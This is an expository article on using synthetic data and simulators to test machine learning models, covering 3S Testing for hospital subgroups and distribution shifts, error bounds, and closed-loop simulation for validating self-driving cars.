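# Standardised Simulation-Based Testing of Machine Learning Models, Reliability and Public Trust

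## The proposal and the argument behind it

Standardised simulation-based testing means checking a machine learning model on artificial cases, under a procedure that its users have agreed on in advance. A machine learning model is a program that works out its rule for making predictions from examples, rather than following a rule that a programmer wrote. Developers usually measure how good the rule is with a held-out test set, which is real data they kept back from training. Artificial test cases are a form of synthetic data, meaning data that a model or program produces rather than data recorded from the world. Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, a report for the Royal Society, trace the idea back at least to the simulation work of Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann in the 1940s.

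The newer idea is to make such tests routine and uniform, so that people could find out how any model behaves in any setting. Boris van Breugel and Mihaela van der Schaar, machine learning researchers then at the University of Cambridge, proposed this in *Beyond Privacy* (April 2023). They expected it to make models more reliable and the public more willing to accept them.

A made-up case shows what the tests would be for. Suppose a hospital with mostly middle-aged patients has a model that predicts, from a patient's record on admission, whether the patient will die within a year. A second hospital, whose patients are much older, wants to use the model. This would change the model's *operating conditions*, meaning the populations, environments and inputs it is used with. It would also introduce a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data that the developers used to train or test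 the model and the data it receives in use.

Suppose the first hospital's held-out test set contains 2,000 patients, of whom 20 are over 85, and the model is right 80% of the time. Over the whole test set, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 2000}$, or about 0.9 percentage points. Over the 20 oldest patients it is about 9 points, so a true accuracy of 80% could easily be measured as 70% or 90%. The second hospital therefore learns almost nothing about how well the model works on its own patients. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, the follow-up paper that introduced 3S Testing, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) note that measurement is worst for small groups, that these groups are often minorities, and that models also tend to perform least consistently on them.

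### Simulating patients that nobody has measured

*Beyond Privacy* proposes generating synthetic records for the missing patients. A generative model (a program that learns to produce new data resembling the data it saw) is trained on real records to capture how their parts relate. The tester then deliberately changes some characteristic of the generated population. Van Breugel and van der Schaar use the example of age. A generator that has learned what patients look like at each age can produce a population older or younger than the original.

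Write $a$ for a patient's age, $z$ for the rest of the record and $y$ for the outcome. The first hospital's patients follow some distribution $p(a)\,p(z,y \mid a)$. The tester picks a new age distribution $q(a)$, and draws synthetic patients from

$$q(a)\,\hat p(z,y \mid a),$$

where $\hat p$ is the generator's estimate of how records and outcomes depend on age. Because the tester can draw as many patients as they like, the test can contain 5,000 people over 85 where the real one had 20. The scarcity has not gone away, though. It now sits inside $\hat p$, which the generator had to learn from those same 20 people and whatever it could carry over from younger ones.

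Van Breugel and van der Schaar name two challenges for this kind of simulation, each corresponding to a part of the formula. One is the quality of the synthetic data, which is hard to quantify. They write that a test is "only as accurate and reliable as the synthetic data we have generated". They see some use even for imperfect data, since developers can use a synthetic test to identify where a model *might* fail and decide which expensive real data to collect.

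The other challenge is choosing meaningful shifts. In the example, $q(a)$ changes only the ages. If the second hospital also treats patients or codes diagnoses differently, even a perfect generator would give the wrong answer. Van Breugel and van der Schaar think testers have to work out such shifts case by case, and want the error in the assumptions carried through to the final result.

It helps to see that these errors add up separately. Let $A(\cdot)$ be the model's accuracy on a given distribution and $r$ the real distribution at the second hospital. Then

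$$A(r) - A(q\hat p) = \big[A(r) - A(qp)\big] + \big[A(qp) - A(q\hat p)\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the error from assuming the wrong shift, and the right-hand bracket is the error from a poor generator. The first hospital can estimate the generator's error from its own records, at least for ages where it has plenty of patients. It cannot estimate the error from a wrong shift without some data from the second hospital.

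### From a useful method to a standard

A careful team could use this technique on a single model, but van Breugel and van der Schaar also suggest that synthetic data may in the long term become "a standardized process for characterizing ML model behaviour", leading to higher reliability, trustworthiness and acceptance. In their conclusion, they predict more firmly that standardised procedures for generating synthetic data will become key components of training, testing and benchmarking. These claims are about standardising somewhat different things, since researchers could agree on how to generate data without agreeing on how to report on models.

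In a footnote, the paper supports the proposal by comparing machine learning with more mature industries. Car manufacturers use wind tunnels and crash tests to meet regulations, and makers of electronic components publish data sheets that state the conditions under which a part will work reliably. The paper adds that machine learning is harder to test because testers cannot always find the data for an equivalent test. A hospital, for example, cannot produce 5,000 patients aged over 85 on demand.

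The comparison conflates two kinds of test result. A data sheet is a *characterisation*, which reports how performance varies with conditions and leaves the decision to the buyer. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which van Breugel and van der Schaar cite, describes a data sheet's contents as operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A crash test that a car must pass before sale is part of a *certification*, in which an authorised body decides whether a system meets set criteria. For example, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, sets pass and fail criteria, and a public authority issues the approval.

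As worded, the 2023 proposal is only for characterisation. In the hospital case, that would be a curve of accuracy against the average age of the patients, with no minimum acceptable accuracy marked. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) takes up the proposal in the same spirit and describes synthetic data as a "probe". The tester varies a single factor, such as lighting, weather or blur, and looks for the conditions under which performance degrades. Certification also requires someone to decide what accuracy is sufficient and for which patients, since the curve does not determine this.

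### Learned generators and hand-built simulators

People use "synthetic data" to mean quite different things, and Jordon and colleagues found no widely accepted definition in 2022. The standards bodies ISO and IEC did not send out a committee draft of their technical report on the concept, *Overview of synthetic data in the context of AI systems*, for comment until February 2026.

Van Breugel and van der Schaar limit their subject to *data-driven synthetic data*, which comes from a generative model fitted to real data to mimic some part of that data's distribution. They explicitly exclude data from user-written equations and physics simulations, which they regard as often over-simplified. Jordon and colleagues include both, along with simulations of many interacting agents, such as traders in a market. A *simulator* is a program that produces test situations from explicit rules, physics or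 expert knowledge. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (2023) draws a similar line between statistical and physical simulation, and warns that synthetic data can introduce blind spots and exaggerate biases.

This exclusion matters for the proposal because regulated simulation testing relies mostly on hand-built simulations. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells makers of medical devices how to justify simulation evidence. The guidance covers models that start from physics, biological mechanisms or other first principles. The agency's page on its *Credibility of Computational Models Program* adds that it does not apply to standalone machine learning models. The draft UN Regulation 185 on automated driving also includes virtual testing, and UN News (2026) reports that the testing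 tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The United Nations (2026) will consider the regulation adopted in January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

A good record for hand-built simulators is weak evidence for learned generators, because the two tend to fail under different conditions. A hand-built simulator can produce situations that nobody has recorded, provided its rules still hold there, but it contains only what its builders put in. A learned generator picks up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it is least dependable where real data are thin. Van Breugel and van der Schaar acknowledge this weakness themselves, and it is awkward for a method meant to test unusual conditions.

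The border between the two types is not sharp. A speaker in an FDA webinar on the guidance said there is no way to separate them clearly, and gave the example of a physics-based model with some learned components. Van Breugel and van der Schaar also combine the two when they suggest using a learned model to make computer-generated images of traffic accidents look more realistic.

### Testing and the other uses of synthetic data

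Most work on synthetic data has had aims other than testing. A hospital might publish artificial records to keep the real ones private, or add artificial patients to a training set that is too small. Records made for privacy should follow the same distribution as the originals without revealing any individual, whereas a test for a new population needs a distribution that differs from the original in the ways that population does.

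Errors in synthetic data can also matter more in testing than in training. Van Breugel and van der Schaar suggest that noisy synthetic data may still help in training, because the additional examples keep a model from overfitting to its few real ones. In a test, errors in the data directly affect the score, so data that is useful for training may not be accurate enough for testing.

The same care applies to warnings. Jordon and colleagues hold that people should evaluate any tool on real data before deploying it, mainly because, they argue, privacy guarantees necessarily distort the data. A tester who works inside the hospital and doesn't need to conceal anyone's identity can avoid that distortion, so the advice may still be right but needs a different reason in that case.

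### Five premises

Van Breugel and van der Schaar do not set out their case in steps. Spelled out, the route from synthetic data to reliable and accepted models seems to need five premises:

1. Real test data leave important operating conditions unmeasured.
2. Synthetic tests can measure how a model performs under those conditions.
3. Testers can establish how accurate the synthetic tests are.
4. A standard can fix the procedure without destroying its value.
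5. Public evidence of reliability leads people to accept models, and gives them good reason to.

The premises can fail independently. Even if testers can never establish how accurate synthetic tests are, the tests might still serve as hints about which real data to collect. Developers could still use test results to build better models even if the public ignores those results.

Premise 1 would be false if testers could cover the important conditions with real data at a tolerable cost, and sometimes they can. Gebru and colleagues describe a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that used real photographs and found that commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. A cheaper option is to reweight the existing data so that the 20 oldest patients count for more. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues object that the result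 then depends on a few heavily weighted cases, which makes it very noisy. The premise would also be weaker if the unmeasured conditions made little difference to performance.

Premise 2 would fail if synthetic failures did not match real ones. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) considers whether testing on synthetic data uncovers exactly the same failure modes as a real environment would, for programs that label every part of a street scene. A synthetic test can raise false alarms and, worse for the hospital, miss real faults. A generator with few old patients to learn from might produce 90-year-olds who resemble 60-year-olds in everything but age, and the model would do well on them even if it failed on real 90-year-olds.

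Premise 3 is in some tension with premise 1. The obvious way to check a synthetic test is to compare it with real results from the same conditions, but the test was run because nobody had such results. Premise 3 would be false if no indirect check could replace that comparison, for instance if agreement with real results at ages 50 to 70 were no evidence of agreement at age 90. Van Breugel and van der Schaar judged the quality measures available in 2023 insufficient. They asked for measures that, among other properties, are interpretable by users and show which groups a dataset misrepresents. They also suggested a protected data clearing house, which would hold real data and automatically check findings from synthetic data against it, while limiting what its answers reveal.

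A standard has to be general, and premise 4 would fail if the shifts worth testing differed so much between uses that any common procedure was either uninformative or wrong. The authors' remark about working out shifts case by case suggests this risk. The choice of generator raises a similar problem. In *From SynthCity to SynthCraft*, the van der Schaar Lab reports a comparison of four generators in which none was best across all datasets and uses. The premise could also fail after a standard was established, if developers learned to fit their models to a published test. There is little to examine directly yet, though the lack of a standard does not show that one is impossible. The lab writes that there is "currently no agreed standard" for evaluating synthetic data, and van der Schaar and three Cambridge colleagues were still calling for standardised frameworks in a 2025 article described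 in the University of Cambridge's *Synthetic data in medical research*.

*Beyond Privacy* cites no evidence for premise 5, which is about people's attitudes. The premise contains two claims that are easy to confuse, one about whether a model deserves trust and the other about whether people trust it, and either can be true without the other. The premise would be false if published test results did not change people's attitudes. It would be false in a more worrying way if the results changed attitudes regardless of their quality, so that doctors at the second hospital were reassured by a good score whether or not the synthetic 90-year-olds resembled real ones.

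## Synthetic test sets learned from real data

The 9-point standard error for the first hospital's 20 patients over 85 shrinks only with the square root of their number. If the true accuracy is 80%, the hospital would need 400 patients over 85 to reduce the standard error to 2 points. This age group makes up 1% of its patients, so the test set would need 40,000 patients in total.

The noise that comes with reweighting can be worked out in the same way. Suppose half of the second hospital's patients are over 85. The tester can imitate that population by counting each of the 20 oldest patients about a hundred times as heavily as each younger one. If the model is right 80% of the time in both age groups, the standard error of the reweighted accuracy is

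$$\sqrt{0.5^2 \times \frac{0.16}{20} + 0.5^2 \times \frac{0.16}{1980}} \approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 points. A simple random sample of about 80 patients from the second hospital would give the same precision. *Rejection sampling*, in which the tester discards real cases at random until the rest have the right mix, runs into the same shortage of old patients.

### How 3S Testing works

Van Breugel and colleagues built 3S Testing ("Synthetic data for Subgroup and Shift Testing") for this problem. It is mainly for data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each characteristic. The tester needs a real test set with known outcomes and the ability to run the model, but not the model's training data.

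The starting point is the ordinary way to measure performance on a subgroup. Let $f$ be the model, $D$ a dataset of records $x$ with outcomes $y$, and $S$ the subgroup. Let $M$ be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The measured accuracy is

$$A(f; D, S) = \frac{1}{|D \cap S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D \cap S} M(f(x), y).$$

3S keeps this formula but uses synthetic data for $D$. The procedure goes as follows:

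1. The tester fits a conditional generator to the real test set. "Conditional" means that the tester can fix some columns and have the generator fill in the rest. The paper uses CTGAN, a generator for tables that learns by trying to fool a second neural network, which tries to tell its rows from real ones.
2. The tester chooses a subgroup, such as women over 75, or a shift, such as a new age distribution.
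3. The tester fixes the chosen columns accordingly and generates all the others, including the outcome.
4. The tester runs the model on the synthetic rows and scores its predictions against the synthetic outcomes.
5. To get an interval, the tester repeats all this with $K$ generators, each trained from a different random starting point.

For a shift, let $X_c$ be the columns whose distribution changes and $X_{\bar c}$ all the others. The synthetic data then follow

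$$p^s(X_c)\, p(X_{\bar c} \mid X_c),$$

where $p^s$ is the new distribution and the generator supplies an estimate of the second factor. This is the formula from the ageing example, with any set of columns in place of age. The tester can make up $p^s$ (say, by adding $s$ years to everyone's age), take it from summary statistics, or use actual columns that the second hospital is willing to share. Trying many values of $s$ gives a curve of accuracy against the size of the shift, which van Breugel and colleagues would like developers to publish in model reports.

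If $A_k$ is the accuracy measured with generator $k$, the final estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(A_k - \hat\mu)^2,$$

and the tester reports $\hat\mu \pm 2\hat\sigma$.

The synthetic outcomes in step 4 matter a lot because the test compares the model's predictions with them, not with what happened to actual patients. If the generator gets a random share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes wrong, a model with true accuracy $A$ will score $A(1-\varepsilon) + (1-A)\varepsilon$. With $A$ at 80% and $\varepsilon$ at 10%, that is 74%. A generator that makes outcomes more predictable than they really are can instead inflate the model's score.

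An earlier tool from IBM Research avoided this problem by not generating outcomes. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes how the tool extracts statistical rules from the training data and lets the user override them, for instance by changing a 3:2 ratio of men to women to 1:1. Without correct outcomes to compare against, the user can't measure the model's accuracy, but can still check whether it treats two people alike when they differ only in sex.

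### How a generator can help without new data

Since the generator learns from the same 20 patients over 85 that are in the real test set, any advantage must come from the other 1,980 patients, who aren't used in the ordinary estimate for the over-85s. A generator can learn from all the patients how variables such as blood pressure and kidney function vary together. It then needs the 20 oldest patients only to learn how they differ from that pattern. Van Breugel and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of two classes, one with very few points. The generator learns the classes' shared shape from the whole dataset, and uses the few points only to learn how far to move it.

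Using a synthetic test set trades variance for bias. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. The real test on 20 patients has no bias, and its typical error is 9 points. Suppose a generator's estimates have a standard deviation of 4 points and a bias of 5 points. Their typical error is $\sqrt{4^2 + 5^2} \approx 6.4$ points, which is smaller than the real test's. If the bias is 10 points, the typical error rises to 10.8 points, and the hospital would do better to test on its 20 patients.

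The size of the bias depends on how closely the oldest patients follow the patterns that hold for everyone else. This is a weakness in the test, because a model is also more likely to fail on patients who don't follow those patterns.

In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that adding synthetic data to the training dataset they were generated from cannot provide information about a different population. At most, it smooths the model's fit. Their analysis leaves out simulations for evaluating models, but the same logic seems to apply. A generator can make better use of what the first hospital's records contain about old patients, but it can't supply facts about the second hospital that those records lack.

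### How accurate the estimates were

Measuring the error in an estimate requires knowing the true value, so Van Breugel and colleagues used datasets large enough to set most of the data aside. In the split they describe, they used 8,400 people to train the model, 2,100 as the test set and 19,600 to approximate the true value. They repeated the experiment with ten different test sets. The five datasets covered US census incomes, Covid-19 patients in Brazil, seriously ill hospital patients, bank customers and drug use. For small groups, such as ethnic minorities, the 3S estimates were generally closer to the true value than those from the real test set.

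They also looked at intersections of two characteristics, such as race and sex. Averaged over three types of model, the error was 11.90 points for 3S and 20.29 for the real test set. This comparison leaves out groups with fewer than 100 cases. With 100 cases, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 points, so small samples alone can't explain an error of 20, and some of 3S's advantage here must have another source. Even with 3S, an error of 12 points is still too large for many purposes.

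An experiment in the paper's appendix gives a clearer picture of when synthetic data help. There the generator learned from the model's training data, which the tester might have if they work for the developer. These are the errors for gradient boosting, a type of model that combines many small decision trees:

| Share of the data | Approximate number of test cases | Error of 3S (points) | Error of real test data (points) |
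|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 7.37 | 1.19 |
| 9% | 190 | 3.44 | 2.56 |
| 3% | 60 | 2.60 | 4.53 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.76 | 6.51 |
| 1% | 20 | 2.23 | 7.73 |

(The numbers of cases assume the usual test set of 2,100 people.) The real test data's error grows as the groups get smaller, as expected. 3S's error doesn't, and for the largest group it is six times that of the real data. Real data had the smaller error for five of the seven model types in each of the two largest groups, while 3S had the smaller error for all seven in the group with a 3% share. The two exceptions in the large groups were random forests and bagging, which both average many decision trees. For these, the real test data were off by 9 or 10 points even with about 1,800 people, where sampling noise should be around 1 point, so something else must have gone wrong.

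For this dataset, the crossover seems to be between 60 and 190 real cases. Van Breugel and colleagues agree that 3S is unnecessary when a group has plenty of real data. They also found that the ensemble's intervals were 10 to 20 points wide when a group had fewer than 10 real cases, and they advise testers to collect more data for such groups instead.

The results are less reassuring for individual patients. A doctor might want to know how well a model works on people who closely resemble a particular patient. For these groups, 3S's estimates were off by 8 to 9 points on average, against 15 to 18 for estimates from real data. But its worst error across ten randomly chosen people ranged from 26 to 50 points, depending on the model.

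The choice of generator also matters a lot. Van Breugel and colleagues compared CTGAN with two other generators on five racial groups. The other two had errors of 16 to 38 points, although all three generators used the same training settings, which may not have suited them equally. CTGAN also produced the data closest to a real validation set, so a tester could have picked it without knowing the true values.

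However, even CTGAN was off by 17.64 points on the second-largest group, which made up 9% of the data. Its error on the two smallest groups was only about 1 point. A tester who trusted the generator because of its good overall score, and worried mainly about the smallest groups, would have missed the problem. If this test set also had 2,100 people, the real cases from the second-largest group alone would have given a standard error of about 3 points.

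### Error bars from several generators

The idea of using several generators comes from *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023). Someone who has only synthetic data can train a model on one part of it and test the model on the rest. On average over five datasets, this gave a score of 0.841, while the model scored 0.738 on real data. The first score was too high because the test data contained the same generator mistakes that the model had learned. Testing on data from other generators, with an ensemble of 20, gave 0.724, which is slightly too low but much closer.

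In the usual form of 3S, the model is trained on real data, so it can't have learned the generator's mistakes. The ensemble shows how uncertain the estimate is. With 5 or 10 generators, the intervals were narrower than those from *bootstrapping* (resampling the real test set many times) and contained the true value more often. However, most of the accuracy results above come from a single generator, because training more takes more computation.

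An ensemble can only reveal errors that differ between its members. Write the result from generator $k$ as

$$A_k = A^* + b + e_k,$$

where $A^*$ is the true accuracy, $b$ is an error that all the generators share and $e_k$ is particular to generator $k$. The variance formula estimates the spread of $e_k$ and contains no trace of $b$. If $b$ is 10 points and the $e_k$ have a standard deviation of 2, the interval will be about 8 points wide and will usually miss the truth. Training more generators doesn't help.

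The generators can be expected to share some errors because they all have the same design and learn from the same test set. If the 20 oldest patients in that set happen to be unusual, every generator learns from them. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* lists systematic errors across generators as a topic for further research. The good coverage in the 3S experiments suggests that these errors were often modest on those datasets, but a tester can't tell from the interval whether they are also modest on a new dataset.

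It would be easy to make the interval look even better by mistake. If the hospital generated 5,000 synthetic patients over 85 and applied the usual formula, the standard error would be under 0.6 points, even though the generator was trained on only 20 real people over 85. Kulynych and colleagues warn that standard formulas give invalid confidence intervals when some rows are synthetic, because they treat every row as an independent observation from the population. For some quantities, special procedures can correct the result with real labelled cases. Without such a procedure, the result could be better or worse than the estimate from real data alone, which Kulynych and colleagues call "epistemic limbo".

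3S beat real data for small groups on several datasets, but this doesn't guarantee that it will work for the hospital. Kulynych and colleagues make a similar point about synthetic patients in clinical trials, arguing that success in replication studies doesn't show that the method worked in a new trial where nobody knows the answer. For small groups, the hospital can get somewhat better evidence from its own data. It could take an age group with plenty of patients, hide all but 20 of them, and see whether 3S recovers the accuracy already measured on the full group. This wouldn't show whether the over-85s are harder to imitate.

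### A theory of the error

Some later work tries to put a limit on how far a synthetic estimate can be from the truth. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, divide the space of possible cases into small regions, typically one around each real test case. Let $F(P_0)$ be the model's true error rate and $F(P_g)$ its error rate on the generator's data. Let $p_i$ be the share of the real population in region $i$, and let $d_i$ be the average absolute difference between the model's loss on a synthetic case and on a real case from that region. With unlimited data,

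$$F(P_0) \ge F(P_g) - \sum_i p_i d_i.$$

The synthetic error rate can exceed the true error rate by no more than the difference in the model's performance on synthetic and real cases of the same kind. This correction shrinks as the generator improves. In a simulation that gradually moved the generator's distribution away from the true one, the gap between the bound and the true error grew from 0.015 to 0.037, almost in proportion to a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions.

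They also derive a version of the bound for limited data and turn it into a method called OSYN, which generates many synthetic cases and selects those that maximise the lower bound. A step in their proof shows that, even before further subtractions, the bound can never exceed the error rate on the *real* test cases, reweighted by how many synthetic cases fall in each region. So the evidence that the model makes mistakes still comes from real outcomes, and the generator mainly affects how much each outcome counts.

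One of their experiments resembles 3S in that the generator learned only from a small test set. A neural network predicted which customers of a Portuguese bank would take up a savings offer, and its true error rate was 10.5%. With CTGAN as the generator, the plain synthetic estimate of that rate was 46.5%, while OSYN gave a lower bound of 8.3%.

This test is somewhat unfair to 3S because Hoang and colleagues deliberately skewed the test set, so that 40% of its customers accepted the offer rather than about 12%. A 3S user who knew the right proportion could have corrected for it. But the skew doesn't explain the whole result. Bootstrapping the same skewed cases gave a lower limit of 24.0%, so the generator seems to have made the result considerably worse.

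For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, OSYN's main weakness is that it gives only a lower bound on the error, which can show that a model is too inaccurate to use but not that it is accurate enough. Hoang and colleagues list the missing upper bound as a limitation. There are also reasons to expect worse results in practice. In their main experiments on real data, the generator learned from the same large dataset that defined the true error. Their advice on settings also relies partly on how close each setting brought the bound to the true error, which a tester wouldn't know.

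### When the relationship itself changes

The remaining error comes from assuming the wrong shift. 3S assumes that when the distribution of the chosen columns changes, the distribution of everything else given those columns stays the same. In the hospital example, this means that 88-year-olds at the second hospital are like those at the first, both in their records and in their chance of dying.

Take a model that is right for 95% of younger patients and 75% of older ones. The first hospital has 80% younger and 20% older patients, so the overall accuracy is

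$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 75\% = 91\%.$$

At the second hospital, half of the patients are older. If the assumption holds, the accuracy there will be

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 75\% = 85\%,$$

and a good synthetic test will predict this.

Now suppose the disease also presents differently in the second hospital's older patients, so that the model is right for only 60% of them. The true accuracy is then

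$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 77.5\%.$$

The synthetic test still gives 85%. Every generator in the ensemble will give roughly that estimate, because each learned about older patients from the first hospital's data, so the interval may also be narrow.

Which data from the second hospital would help depends on how its older patients differ. If they have different symptoms and the symptoms are in the record, the tester can include the symptom columns in $X_c$ and sample them from the second hospital's data. If the same symptoms carry a different risk of death, data on symptoms won't reveal the problem, and the tester needs data on outcomes. A small sample may be enough. With 100 older patients from the second hospital whose outcomes are known, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 75% fairly reliably.

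Van Breugel and colleagues leave changes in the relationship between features and outcomes (often called *concept drift*) outside the scope of 3S. In one set of experiments, they shifted a single column at a time and compared estimates of accuracy with the "true" accuracy under that shift. Rejection sampling from the small test set was off by 16 to 25 points on average, depending on the dataset, and 3S did better. But they created the true shifted data by rejection sampling from the large real dataset, so everything else kept its relationship to the shifted column by construction. The experiment therefore shows that 3S works well with little data when its assumption that these relationships stay the same is true.

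In a harder test, Van Breugel and colleagues used prostate cancer records from the United States and the United Kingdom. They trained the models and the generator on the American data. They then sampled a few columns from the British data, generated the rest, and estimated how accurately the models would predict deaths in Britain. The average error with 3S was 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the unadjusted American test set and 18.0 for rejection sampling. 3S also ranked the models in the right order. Rejection sampling had a lower error for one type of model, AdaBoost, at 2.8 points against 5.1 for 3S. Three specialised methods that used the complete British records without the outcomes had average errors of 20 to 25 points.

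This is the best evidence that 3S can handle a real change of population, since nobody arranged for the assumption to hold. However, van Breugel and colleagues selected patients from both datasets so that half had died, whereas 94% of the original American patients had survived. This removed any difference in death rates between the countries, which a hospital would normally have to deal with. The result also depended on how much the tester knew about the British patients. When the tester had only one column of the British data, the assumption failed and the estimates were poor.

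They repeated the exercise with Covid-19 patients in Brazil, using data from the south to predict accuracy in the north. The average error was 4.5 points for 3S, 14.2 for rejection sampling and 22.6 for the unadjusted test set. For a neural network, however, 3S was off by 17.8 points, and all three specialised methods did better. In both real shifts, then, 3S had good average results, but another method was better for at least one model. The error in such a test also depends partly on the populations. A low error suggests that, given the columns the tester could see, British and American prostate cancer patients were similar in the ways that mattered to the models. This might not hold for another disease or another pair of hospitals.

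### Letting the tester change the relationship

A tester who suspects that the relationship changes can build the change into the data by hand. Segal, Fieggen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Generalisation Gap*, describe a generator for doing this with imaginary patients at several hospitals. It doesn't learn from real records. The user specifies the features and the sizes of their effects, and the program calculates each patient's risk as

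$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{risk}_i) = \sum_j \beta_j X_{ij} + \sum_k \gamma_k Z_{ik} + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is patient $i$'s value for feature $j$, the $Z_{ik}$ are interactions between features, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The user can give each hospital its own share of patients with the outcome. Unlike in 3S, the user can also change the coefficients $\beta_j$ from one hospital or demographic group to another. In the example, the tester could make a blood marker less informative for older patients at the second hospital, and plot the model's accuracy as the marker gets weaker. The curve would show how weak the marker must get before the accuracy falls from 85% to 77.5%.

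It wouldn't show whether the marker really is weaker there. Segal and colleagues checked that the generated hospitals had the specified outcome rates, and that a standard statistical analysis could recover the specified effects. These checks confirm that the program generates data as specified, but not that the simulated patients resemble real patients at any particular hospital. Segal and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to isolate the causes of failure, and real data usually mix several causes. They describe their tool as a way to test models before validation on real data from several hospitals, which they still regard as the gold standard.

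## Simulators and the measurement of rare failures

With 400 patients over 85, the first hospital could measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 2 percentage points. But some failures are so rare that a test set of that size would almost certainly contain none. In the United States, 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

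The simplest version of the calculation assumes a perfect record. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. If each mile counts as a trial, showing a death rate no higher than the US one takes

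$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% is much harder, because the tester would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the US rate this means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Fleets have grown a lot since 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths over that distance.

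The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's total combines miles from many software versions. A developer can't wait for another 275 million miles to assess a new version, and needs some evidence before letting it drive at all. Simulation can provide such evidence quickly and without injuring anyone.

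### A simulator that reacts

The hospital's model makes one prediction for each test record, and the prediction has no effect on the record. When a car brakes, by contrast, it changes everything its sensors measure afterwards. A *closed-loop* simulator reproduces this feedback. At each step, typically a fraction of a second, it calculates what the sensors would measure and passes this to the driving software, which chooses how to steer and brake. A model of the vehicle then works out where the car goes, a traffic model moves the other road users, and the cycle starts again. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write one step as

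$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulated world and $x_t$ is a *disturbance*, such as another driver's swerve or an error in a sensor. The tester controls only the disturbances. The function $f$ includes the driving software, which the tester can treat as a black box.

When a test replays recorded data, the software's actions don't affect its later inputs. Suppose the software brakes at 3 metres per second squared where the driver in the recording didn't. After two seconds, the car should be 6 metres behind its recorded position, but the next camera image still comes from the recorded position. The test can show whether the software recognises a pedestrian in that image, but not whether it would have stopped in time. In a common compromise, the tested car moves freely while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. A vehicle behind then doesn't react to the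 braking and may hit the car, and a tester could mistake the collision for a fault in the software. Replay tests and closed-loop tests, where the software's actions do affect its later inputs, can identify different inputs as causes of failure, according to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*.

The simulator also needs scenarios, which describe the road, the weather, the other road users and what they do. Experts can list these scenarios. In PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving, experts described them at three levels of detail. "A car cuts in" is a functional scenario. A logical scenario adds ranges for the car's speed and distance, and a concrete scenario takes a single value from each range so that a computer can run it.

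Testers can also reconstruct scenarios from driving logs or crash reports. Waymo simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence about the crashes that people have, but it can't show how often the software would cause crashes that a human driver wouldn't.

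Generative world models are a newer source of scenarios, and developers were using them in 2025 and 2026. These networks learn from recorded driving to predict what a car's sensors will measure next, given what the car does. Like other learned generators, they are least reliable where real data are scarce, and crashes and near-crashes make up very little of recorded driving.

How much the choice of source matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Testing with an expert's list can show that a car fails when another car cuts in closely, but not how often this will happen, because the list doesn't include how often such cut-ins occur. Logs can supply frequencies for common events. A tester using a world model would have to check whether it generates close cut-ins as often as they occur on real roads.

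### Searching for failures

Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. People easily confuse searching for failures with estimating their probability, partly because of the terminology. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that researchers sometimes call the proportion of test runs that fail the "failure rate". For a search method, this number measures how good the method is at finding failures, so a better search will produce a higher "failure rate" for the same car.

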